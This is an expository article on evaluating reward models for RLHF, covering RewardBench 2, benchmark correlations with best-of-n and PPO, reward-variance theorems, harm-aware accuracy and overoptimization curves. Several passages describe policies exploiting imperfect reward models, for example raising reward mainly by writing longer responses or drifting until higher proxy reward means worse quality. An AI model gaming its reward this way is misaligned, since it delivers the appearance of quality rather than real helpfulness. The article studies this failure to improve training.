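| Precise instruction following | 160 | An answer that obeys an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | A correct solution, at levels from middle school to college |
| Safety | 450 | Refusing or complying, whichever is appropriate |
| Focus | 495 | An answer to the actual question, not a slightly different one |
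| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers over every incorrect one |

The team used different checks for different domains. Two language models had to agree on whether an answer was factual, programs tested whether responses met the exact constraints, and the team checked every math and safety example by hand. For precise instructions, a single language model wrote all the responses to a prompt, so that general writing quality would not determine the result of the comparison.

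In every domain of RewardBench 2 except Ties, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct response out of four. Guessing therefore scores 25%, compared with 50% when there are only two responses. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, but the format explains part of the drop. A reward model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would score the correct response above all three incorrect ones only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

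Ties covers questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow," where several answers are equally good. Its score combines two tests. Every correct answer should score higher than every incorrect one, and the gap between the lowest correct answer and the highest incorrect one should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. Suppose "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.0 and "brown" 1.5. The order is right, but the gap of 0.5 between "green" and "brown" is smaller than the spread of 1.0 between "red" and "green." A policy trained on these scores would gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than from "brown" to "green," so it could lose variety for no benefit.

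*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) proposes replacing this combined score with separate measures of how well a reward model tells good answers from bad ones and how well it avoids distinguishing between equally good answers. Clustering the rewards improved the average of the two measures for every reward model tested.

The overall score is the plain average of the six domains, so each Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as each Focus prompt. In the results published with the benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 led with 84.1. LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter judge from Contextual AI, scored 82.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also used as a judge, scored 79.5. Accurate judges that write out a verdict may not be equally useful in training. The models differ more within individual domains. Gemini beat the Skywork model on Math, 89.8 to 77.6, but lost on Focus, 80.5 to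 98.4. Precise instruction following was the hardest domain, and Skywork's 66.3 was the best score there among the leading models.

The newer benchmarks rank reward models in much the same order as the first one. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.97 with the original RewardBench and 0.96 with RM-Bench. Three of the 17 were deliberately bad, which makes a high correlation more likely. The two RewardBench versions correlated less strongly for reward models from other developers. Malik and colleagues suspect that some of those developers had tuned their models to the first version.

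### Benchmark scores predict best-of-n results

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 against both main uses of a reward model. For best-of-n, they generated 16 responses to each prompt in seven evaluations, using an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained only by supervised fine-tuning. The evaluations covered mathematics, coding, general reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and open-ended chat. For each of 113 reward models, the researchers took the response it scored highest on each prompt and graded that response as the language model's answer.

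The reward models' average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their average results on the seven evaluations. Factuality was the most predictive domain, and Math scores were especially good at predicting results in mathematics and coding. Focus and Ties were less predictive, probably because none of the seven evaluations directly measured those skills.

This is strong evidence for using the benchmark to choose a reward model for best-of-n, but the conditions made differences between reward models easy to see. The 113 reward models ranged widely in quality, and a high correlation across a wide range doesn't guarantee the right order among the top few. The researchers also chose a fairly weak language model to write the responses, because they found that with stronger ones more of the 16 responses were correct and the choice of reward model made less difference.

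### PPO results level off

The second experiment used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Each run started from the same Tulu model and used prompts from Tulu's preference data and a KL coefficient of 0.05. The researchers tried various training settings and reported the checkpoint (a version of the policy saved during training) with the highest average score on nine tasks. The starting policy averaged 54.1. The table groups the reward models by base model and training data.

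| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with Tulu data or both datasets | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

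The benchmark identified the bad reward models, but it didn't help choose among the nine in the first row. Their benchmark scores differed by up to 19 points, while their PPO results differed by at most 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark, the second lowest of the nine. The correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results within this group is about −0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with only nine reward models.

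All nine reward models produced policies about as good as a Tulu model that averaged 60.3 after direct preference optimization on the same preference data. Reporting only the best checkpoint may also have hidden some differences, since a reward model that became misleading late in training could still look as good at its peak as one that didn't.

Of the 17 reward models, the three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct scored highest on both the benchmark and best-of-16. However, the one with the top benchmark score, 72.9, raised the PPO policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. Lowering the KL coefficient to 0.0325 did not close the gap with the Tulu-based reward models. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same model lineage as the policy. The two lineages share a pretrained Llama model and differ only in later training. The experiment shows a clear drop but doesn't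 identify its cause, and it used only three reward models and one starting policy.

The reward models fitted only to Skywork data may have produced weaker policies because their training data did not include the prompts used in PPO. While developing Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse. They therefore took the RLHF prompts from the reward model's preference data.

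Nemotron-Cascade also shows that a policy can improve a lot with a reward model from a different lineage. Its reward model started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and its policies from pretrained models of the later Qwen3 generation, yet RLHF raised the three policies' Arena-Hard scores by 18 to 20 points. No run used a reward model from the policy's own lineage, which might have done even better.

### Larger reward models and longer answers

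Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on the same preference data, starting from Qwen2.5 Instruct models of four sizes. Scores on the original RewardBench rose only slightly with model size.

| Parameters | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| 7 billion | 92.0 |
| 14 billion | 93.2 |
| 32 billion | 93.6 |
| 72 billion | 95.2 |

The researchers then used reward models from this range to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The 72-billion-parameter reward model gave the best Arena-Hard results with style control, a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting. With the smallest reward model, the policy scored much lower with style control than without it. That policy's reward rose largely because its responses got longer, whereas lengths stayed much more stable with the largest reward model. The policy also scored about 3 points higher on AIME 2025, a mathematics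 competition, with the largest reward model than with the smallest. The choice of reward model changed coding scores by less than 1 point.

Reward models only three points apart on RewardBench therefore differed greatly in how easily a policy could earn reward by writing more. Wang and colleagues suggest that RewardBench scores above 90 are close to saturation, and that further gains are a poor guide to how helpful the policy will be. In their experience, low-scoring reward models usually led to poor policies, but the highest-scoring one did not always lead to the best policy.

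These results seem to conflict with the plateau that Malik and colleagues found, perhaps because the two teams measured different things. Malik and colleagues averaged results over nine tasks, while Wang and colleagues saw the clearest effect of size on a single benchmark of open-ended chat. The small effect on coding is more consistent with the plateau. Wang and colleagues also trained with little or no KL penalty, which gave the policy more freedom to exploit a weak reward model.

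The training method can partly make up for a small reward model. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, a set of changes to stabilize training moved the best checkpoint from step 350 to step 950 and raised the Arena-Hard score from 46.6 to 50.8. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model and a stronger policy, the same changes made almost no difference.

### Which comparisons make a useful benchmark

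The benchmarks described so far differ in many ways at once, so their results can't show which design choices matter. Kim and colleagues compared 16 benchmark designs in mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. They used 14 publicly available reward models.

They first measured how badly each reward model misled best-of-n. For 500 problems, a policy wrote up to 1,024 solutions each, and the reward model chose its favorite from groups of increasing size. At the largest size, the selected solutions were 5.93 nats from the initial policy by the standard formula. The researchers fitted one curve to the proxy reward of the selected solutions and another to their true reward. They defined the degree of overoptimization as

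γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true-reward curve)

A γ of zero means that the proxy reward tracked true quality throughout. The researchers calculated γ with two versions of true reward, actual correctness and the score of a strong reward model. γ was closely related to results after best-of-64 and PPO, and explained more than 70% of the variation in PPO results. But calculating it takes over 500,000 model evaluations for each reward model, so they looked for a benchmark that would predict γ with less computation.

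The table shows how well several designs predicted γ for two policies, with correctness as the true reward. The numbers are r², the share of the variation in γ that a linear fit on the benchmark scores explains.

| Correct responses | Incorrect responses | MetaMath-Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
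| One GPT-4o response in three styles | One GPT-4o response in three styles | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first row uses the design of RewardBench's mathematics section, and accuracy on it predicted almost nothing. Having GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions step by step raised r² only to 0.18 for the MetaMath policy. Keeping the human solutions but drawing the incorrect ones from various models raised it to 0.25. Making both changes raised it to 0.82, so the benchmark needed incorrect responses that came from many sources and looked like the correct ones.

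The third row follows RM-Bench in restyling a single response. This made the comparisons less varied than collecting responses from different models, and the results were less predictive. The fourth row is close to RewardBench 2's format of one correct and three incorrect responses. An earlier paper, *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, also found that comparing one correct response with many incorrect ones tracked policy results better than RewardBench did.

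The benchmark designs that best predicted overoptimization were not always the best at predicting PPO results. One design had an r² close to 0.9 for γ but 0.74 for PPO, while another had an r² above 0.83 for PPO. The scoring rule may explain part of this. Kim and colleagues found that strict accuracy, which requires every correct response to beat every incorrect one, worked well for best-of-n. Averaging over all pairs worked better for PPO, perhaps because PPO learns from the scores of many responses and not only the top one. Small differences between designs may also be due to chance, since the comparison used 14 reward models.

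There is less evidence outside mathematics. Kim and colleagues tested nine reward models on code and safety, using only best-of-16. Their design tracked results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench in both areas, but in safety the linear relationship was not statistically significant. RM-Bench had a strong negative correlation with safety results, which might be partly due to the language model used to judge those results.

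### Using a benchmark score to choose

A benchmark is a short test, most useful for eliminating bad reward models before reinforcement learning begins. When Wang and colleagues built a reward model on Qwen3-14B in its "thinking" mode, it scored 46.4 on RewardBench, below the 50 expected from guessing, which was enough to rule it out. With that mode turned off, the same model scored 91.7.

For best-of-n, a developer can reasonably pick a reward model from the top of a current benchmark, giving more weight to scores in the domains closest to the intended use. A mathematics tutor and a creative-writing assistant need different reward models, even if the two candidates have the same average score.

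The downloadable reward model with the highest benchmark score may be a poor choice for policy-gradient training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use its data and methods to train a new reward model, starting from a model in the same lineage as their policy. The reward model's training prompts should also resemble those planned for reinforcement learning. If several candidates remain, developers can compare them in short training runs on their own tasks and check whether responses are simply getting longer.

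Some of this testing would still be needed even if the benchmark were perfectly built. A fixed set of responses can't show how much a reward model's scores will vary across a particular policy's responses, and plain accuracy counts every ranking error equally, although some do much more harm in training than others.

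## Why an accurate reward model can still be a poor teacher

Two papers from October 2024 reported that more accurate reward models did not reliably produce better policies. In one, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models against reward models of varying accuracy and judged the results with separate, highly accurate models for each task. Moderately accurate reward models produced the best results. The researchers also tracked KL divergence and concluded that these reward models made training more balanced and stable than the most accurate ones did.

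Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to very different policies. They made 10 reward models from the same Llama 3 model by flipping different shares of the training labels. Each served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, the researchers measured how much of the possible gain in gold reward remained when they optimized for the proxy instead. The rank correlation between accuracy and the remaining gain was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

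Purely random errors would not produce such differences. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. The reward model then orders 75% of pairs correctly, and when a developer selects high-scoring responses, on average half of the gain in score is a gain in true quality. If errors were always of this kind, reward models with the same accuracy would give the same share. But Wen and colleagues found pairings with similar accuracy and different outcomes. In some, the gold reward hardly fell under heavier optimization, while in others it fell noticeably.

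### Reward variance limits the speed of training

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a policy-gradient update also depends on how far apart they are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this spread with reward variance:

reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − r̄(x))²

Here y is a response drawn from the policy, and r̄(x) is the average reward of such responses to prompt x. The variance also equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently drawn responses to the same prompt. Because the responses come from the policy, the same reward model can have high variance with one policy and low variance with another.

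Consider a policy that gives only three responses to some prompt, and two reward models that score them.

| Response | Probability | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| Best | 0.02 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Average reward | | 0.505 | 0.167 |
| Reward variance | | 0.00003 | 0.017 |

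Both reward models use one scale across all prompts, so the difference does not come from units. Model A may give widely different scores to the responses to other prompts, but it gives nearly the same score to the responses to this one.

The effect on training is easiest to see in a policy with one adjustable number per response, where a higher number makes that response more likely. An exact policy-gradient step, ignoring the KL penalty, changes each number in proportion to

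π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − r̄(x))

For the best response, this comes to 0.0003 with model A and 0.017 with model B, about 57 times as much. Model A also raises the middle response's number about eight times as fast as the best one's, because the policy gives the middle response far more often. Model B's ranking error makes it raise the worst response's number too, at first almost as fast as the best one's, until the average reward passes 0.2.

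Razin and colleagues proved a general limit on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount:

training time ≥ C · (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance is calculated for the initial policy and averaged over the training prompts. The minimum time applies to gains in proxy reward and gold reward, with or without a KL penalty. The factor C depends on the size of the gain, the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. If every training prompt were like the one in the table, the minimum time for model A would be about eight times that for model B.

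The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient shrinks along with the reward variance. The researchers also showed that the higher derivatives shrink, which keeps the gradient from growing quickly after a few steps. The result is only a lower limit on training time, so high variance does not guarantee fast progress.

A second theorem shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy far more slowly than a very inaccurate one. For any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to produce a given gain in gold reward, because it gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write. Another reward model misorders almost every pair but produces the same gain in a time roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is the initial probability of some good response. It gives that response a high score and scrambles the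 rest. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models work well and others badly, so the theorem does not imply that accuracy is harmful.

Both theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates each gradient from a few sampled responses. The first theorem, which bounds training time, applies to ordinary language models, but the second applies only to policies that store a separate number for each response. In such a policy, learning that one response is good does not change the relative probabilities of similar responses.

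Multiplying all the rewards by 10 would raise the variance 100-fold, but it would also multiply the noise in the estimated gradients. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this scaling did not change their results. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which rescales each prompt separately, and the theorems do not cover this. The researchers suggest training reward models to leave larger gaps between the scores of different responses, or combining several reward models so that it matters less if one gives responses nearly equal scores.

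### Tests on small language models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an open reward model called ArmoRM as the gold reward. They also trained five new reward models on preference pairs labeled by ArmoRM. The models differed only in how many of their training prompts came with the policy's own responses, while the remaining prompts came with responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which kept every ranking intact but almost erased the differences between scores on those prompts. They then put all the rewards on a common scale, using 5,000 responses to 500 prompts.

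| Reward used for training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on no on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, flattened on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy improved much more slowly when trained on the flattened gold reward than on the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. This advantage was temporary because gains from a proxy level off sooner and can reverse. Policies trained on accurate rewards also reached a given level of gold reward with less KL divergence from the initial policy.

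The fully on-policy reward model had the highest variance and on-policy accuracy of the five, but a benchmark built from other models' responses would have ranked it last. The researchers found that reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy were poor teachers. Wen and colleagues found less benefit from testing on the policy's own responses. Replacing RewardBench's original responses with the policy's own raised the correlation between accuracy and PPO results only from 0.61 to 0.65 and lowered the correlation for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64.

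The next table shows how well different measurements predicted the gain in gold reward after one epoch, in the main experiment and three variations. The last column averages reward variance with accuracy on both kinds of responses.

| Policy and setting | Reward variance | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.83 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.41 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
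| Pythia 1B, different gold reward | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.26 | −0.51 | 0.29 |

Variance and accuracy together predicted the gain better than either did alone. Variance alone was also a strong predictor, but not for the smaller policy. In the last row, the five learned reward models had similar variances, from 0.69 to 0.76, so variance could explain little of the difference in their gains. The negative correlations for accuracy arise partly from the design, because each experiment included a perfectly accurate reward that the researchers had deliberately flattened. Each correlation is also calculated from only a handful of rewards.

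In a further experiment with the 1-billion-parameter policy, the researchers multiplied each reward model's rewards by a constant so that all had the same average variance at the start of training. The variance measured before this rescaling still correlated at 0.94 with the gain in proxy reward, though only at 0.28 with the gain in gold reward. Rescaling therefore did not remove the differences in training speed, which complicates the explanation. One possible reason is that a single multiplier for each reward model leaves the variance unevenly divided among the prompts, as in the flattened reward.

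### Different policies need different reward models

Model B in the example above worked because the policy gave the best response 2% of the time. Suppose another policy gives it only once in 10,000 tries and splits the rest evenly between the other two responses, which Model B ranks in the wrong order. The variance of Model B's scores falls from 0.017 to 0.0026, and about 97% of that remaining variance comes from the misranked pair. For this policy, the scores therefore mostly reward a shift toward the worse of those two responses.

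Razin and colleagues turned this idea into a third theorem. They take two good responses and two reward models, each of which gives a high score to only one response, a different one for each model. If a policy already produces the first response fairly often, it improves quickly with the reward model that favors that response but can take arbitrarily long to improve with the other. The reverse is true for a policy that already produces the second response fairly often, even if both policies start with the same average gold reward, so no ranking of reward models that ignores the policy can be right for both.

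The team also trained several policies with four public reward models. The table shows each reward model's score on the original RewardBench and the gains in gold reward for three of the policies, averaged over three runs.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B, supervised fine-tuning | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
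| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

A different reward model worked best for each policy, although the top two were almost tied for Pythia. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance with all three policies and produced the largest gains in its own score, the proxy reward, but it never produced the best policy. With the fine-tuned Llama, for example, proxy reward rose by 0.898 and gold reward by only 0.274. High variance speeds up learning of whatever the reward model favors, including outputs that it mistakenly scores highly.

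The choice of algorithm may matter too. When the researchers replaced RLOO with GRPO, the Tulu reward model fell from first to last for the fine-tuned Llama, but all four gains with GRPO were within 0.016 of each other.

Low reward variance could help explain why Malik and colleagues got weak PPO results from accurate reward models of a different lineage from the policy. They did not report the variance, so this is a guess. A developer can measure the variance before training by sampling a few responses per prompt from the policy and scoring them with the reward model.

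### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Reward variance shows how spread out the scores are, but not which ones are wrong. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors by their effect on how quickly the gold reward rises. It uses the same kind of update as the three-response example, in which a response's influence on the policy depends on its probability and on how far its reward is above average.

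| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful | Training favors the bad response |
| A bad response, likelier than the best one, gets a middling score | Harmful | The policy can stall on it |
| A wrong score is below the policy's average | Benign | Training makes the response less likely anyway |
| A very unlikely response gets a wrong score | Benign | It has little influence on the updates |
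| A mediocre response, likelier than the best one, gets a low score | Beneficial | The policy does not stall on it |

Errors that are usually benign can sometimes do harm. Scoring a response below the average is damaging if that response is the best one. The result for unlikely responses holds only for a limited training time, and the threshold below which a response's probability is safely low shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. A rare response with a very high score can therefore become a problem in a long training run.

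The beneficial case is the most surprising, because training on a wrong reward can work better than training on the right one. Suppose a policy gives a mediocre response 90% of the time, a bad one 8% and the best one 2%, with gold rewards of 0.8, −1 and 1. The average reward is 0.66. The best response is further above the average, but the mediocre one is so much more common that its logit (the score the policy converts into a probability) rises about 19 times as fast. The best response's probability therefore falls at first, even though the training reward is correct.

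If the proxy instead gives the mediocre response a reward of −1, the average reward falls to −0.96. Only the best response is now above the average, so its probability rises immediately.

Shang and colleagues proved that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long. Let p be the initial probability of the best response. When the policy trains on the gold reward, the time to get close to the maximum grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13). When the mediocre response gets the lowest score, the time grows no faster than p^(−1). The gap between the two grows without limit as p shrinks. The theorem therefore guarantees a long delay in absolute terms, but the exponents are so close that the two powers differ by a factor of only about three at p = 1 in a million. Their simulations show the same stalling with both exact and sampled gradients.

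Reward variance measured before training does not predict this failure. In the example, it is 0.24 with the gold reward and 0.08 with the altered one, even though the gold reward is the one that causes the stall. By the time the policy gives the mediocre response 99% of the time and the best one 1%, the variance under the gold reward has fallen to 0.0004, leaving the policy almost nothing to learn from.

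The theory simplifies real training by considering only a single prompt, exact gradients and policies that compute each response's probability from a fixed list of features. The stalling theorem also assumes that the responses have no features in common and leaves out the KL penalty. If the mediocre and best responses instead have similar features, learning the first may help the policy reach the second, and if they are very similar, the partial reward can even be necessary. If their features point in opposite directions, the delay gets longer and the policy may never reach the best response.

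Shang and colleagues showed both the benefit and the risk of withholding partial credit. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to begin every response with a verb and to start each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When each constraint earned half a point, the policy learned only the easier one. When only fully correct responses earned a reward, the policy learned both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest, because success depended on sampling enough correct responses early. Both schemes tended to work with a pair of constraints that the initial policy met about equally often. With some other pairs, partial credit worked even though one constraint was much harder at first.

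### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used the theory to change how accuracy counts errors. Their harm-aware accuracy counts a comparison as correct if

highest rejected score < max(preferred score, policy's average score on the prompt)

It therefore does not penalize a ranking error when every rejected response scores below the policy's current average. Training would probably make those responses less likely, so their order matters less. The average comes from 10 sampled responses per prompt, which takes little compute compared with a reinforcement learning run. The researchers also tried giving less weight to comparisons between unlikely responses, but this did not help consistently.

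They tested the measure with 13 public reward models and four policies, again using ArmoRM as the gold reward. The table shows accuracy on the training prompts and the gain in gold reward for five of the reward models.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Accuracy | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | OLMo 2 1B SFT | Qwen3 1.7B Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (Llama) | 84.1 | 79.6% | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 2.18 |
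| OffsetBias 8B | 64.8 | 86.4% | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 2.19 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | not listed | 85.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 2.26 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 39.0 | 82.8% | 0.22 | −1.95 | 0.28 | −0.97 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 30.6 | 77.8% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 2.01 |

For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the reward model with the lowest RewardBench 2 score gave the second-largest gain of the 13, and the one with the highest score gave the second-smallest. In a separate evaluation, a GPT model compared each trained policy with its starting version. For this Llama, the least accurate reward model produced the highest win rate, 77%, and the most accurate produced the lowest, 65%.

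InternLM2 is the most extreme case. Of the 13 reward models, it gave OLMo the largest gain, but the smaller Llama trained with it won only 0.9% of comparisons with its starting version. Plain accuracy can't predict this difference because it is the same for every policy. Harm-aware accuracy didn't predict it here either, since it was nearly the same for both policies, at 85.4% for OLMo and 85.0% for the smaller Llama.

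Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than plain accuracy. Choosing by plain accuracy would have meant picking OffsetBias for all four policies. Compared with the best available reward model, that choice would have lost 26% of the possible gain for the larger Llama, 18% for the smaller one, 16% for OLMo and 3% for Qwen. Choosing by harm-aware accuracy would have found the best reward model for both Llamas, lost 22% for OLMo and made no difference for Qwen. Qwen's untrained responses scored so low that almost every error still counted under harm-aware accuracy.

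Even so, no version of accuracy had a rank correlation above 0.4 with the gains in these main experiments, and some correlations were negative. Accuracy predicted the gains less well when measured on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts. Shang and colleagues suggest that rankings may contain too little information about the true reward, and that existing benchmarks may not cover the relevant prompts and responses.

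The choice of gold reward may also affect these results. The team repeated the experiment on the smaller Llama with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model as the gold reward. The five other Skywork-Reward-V2 models took the top five places, whereas they had ranked in the middle with ArmoRM as the gold reward. Rank correlations with the gains, calculated from the published averages, are about 0.76 for plain accuracy and 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy, far higher than in the main experiments. Reward models trained on similar data probably favor some of the same responses, so part of this agreement may reflect their similarity more than their quality. Without human judgments of the policies, these experiments can't show how well accuracy predicts true quality.

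### Best-of-n needs only the right order

In best-of-n sampling, the reward model only has to identify the best response in a group, so the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n with any policy and any n, because it always picks the response with the highest gold reward in the group.

In the three-response example, model A is better than model B for selecting responses, although it would train a policy much more slowly. With 16 draws, the best response appears in about 28% of groups, and both models select it. In nearly all the other groups, model A selects the middle response and model B selects the worst.

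This helps explain why accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results in the experiments by Wen and colleagues and in those for RewardBench 2. But the guarantee holds only when accuracy is perfect. Two reward models that each order 80% of pairs correctly can still produce different best-of-n results if one makes more of its mistakes among the best responses.

Wen and colleagues also found that the most predictive test comparisons depend on the optimization method. For best-of-n, they were between a middling response and a worse one, and for PPO, between a top response and a middling one. The researchers attribute this to PPO optimizing more aggressively, so that the policy comes to produce mostly high-scoring responses and the reward model has to tell those apart.

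## How the gap between reward and true quality grows under optimization

Ranking accuracy and reward variance describe a reward model at the start of training. As training continues, the policy writes responses that were rare or absent at the start, and the reward model may score them inaccurately. To measure the effect, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with PPO against an early version of their reward model. They varied the KL coefficient so that some policies moved much further from the initial policy than others. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the Reddit posters.

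Under light optimization, the labelers liked the summaries more. With more optimization, their preference fell behind the reward model's predictions and then dropped, until higher reward went with worse summaries. One policy in the series had moved 250 nats from the initial policy, while the team's final large model moved only 14.

When the researchers used best-of-n to select summaries by ROUGE, the older word-overlap measure, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they selected by a learned reward.

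### Measuring the gap with a gold reward

Gao and colleagues could trace such curves in much more detail because they replaced the labelers with a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model. They took this model and the general-instruction prompts from the InstructGPT project. Their main policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already learned from human demonstrations.

The gold model compared pairs of the policy's responses and always marked the one with the higher gold reward as preferred, so the labels contained no random noise. The researchers trained the proxy reward models on 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and PPO, and recorded the gold reward throughout. In most PPO runs they set the KL penalty to zero, so that no penalty limited how far the policy moved from its starting point.

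To compare reward models, they shifted every model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero. They also rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of one, so a gold reward of 1 means one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which response a 12-million-parameter proxy selected as the number of samples grew.

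| Samples | Selected response | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A hole drilled in rock to look for fossils | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward of the selected answer cannot fall as n grows, because the earlier samples remain candidates. The correct answer, a sponge, appeared within the first 10 samples, but a later sample that answered "a tornado" received a higher proxy reward. The gold model is only a stronger reward model, and it also made a mistake by scoring the pothole above the sponge. Results for single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

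### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. Two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

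The coefficient a mainly sets how fast gold reward rises, and b sets how strongly the gains shrink as the policy moves away from its starting point. Each combination of method and reward model has its own values of a and b. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | a − 2b · d | a − b − b · log d |
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
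| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b · e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance d where the whole gain is gone | a/b | e^(a/b) |

(A caption in the original paper gives a/(2b) as the peak reward for best-of-n, but it is the distance at which the peak occurs.)

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, values chosen for easy arithmetic, the best-of-n formula gives a peak gold reward of 1 at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to about 147 samples. Gold reward returns to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, but getting there would take about 24 million samples. The compute needed for sampling usually stops a developer long before the gain disappears.

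For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.5, gold reward peaks at 1.36 when d = e, a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats. The gain falls to zero at about 55 nats. A policy can go that far because ordinary training steps keep moving it, and the compute needed for sampling does not prevent this.

The reinforcement-learning peak is also very sensitive to b. Lowering b by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4, moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. The same proportional cut in the best-of-n example moves the peak from 4 to 6.25 nats and raises its height from 1 to 1.25. A developer who estimates b from a short run could therefore badly misjudge when to stop a long one.

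The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They chose the reinforcement-learning formula by trying several alternatives on the data. That formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite, but versions without this flaw fitted or extrapolated less well.

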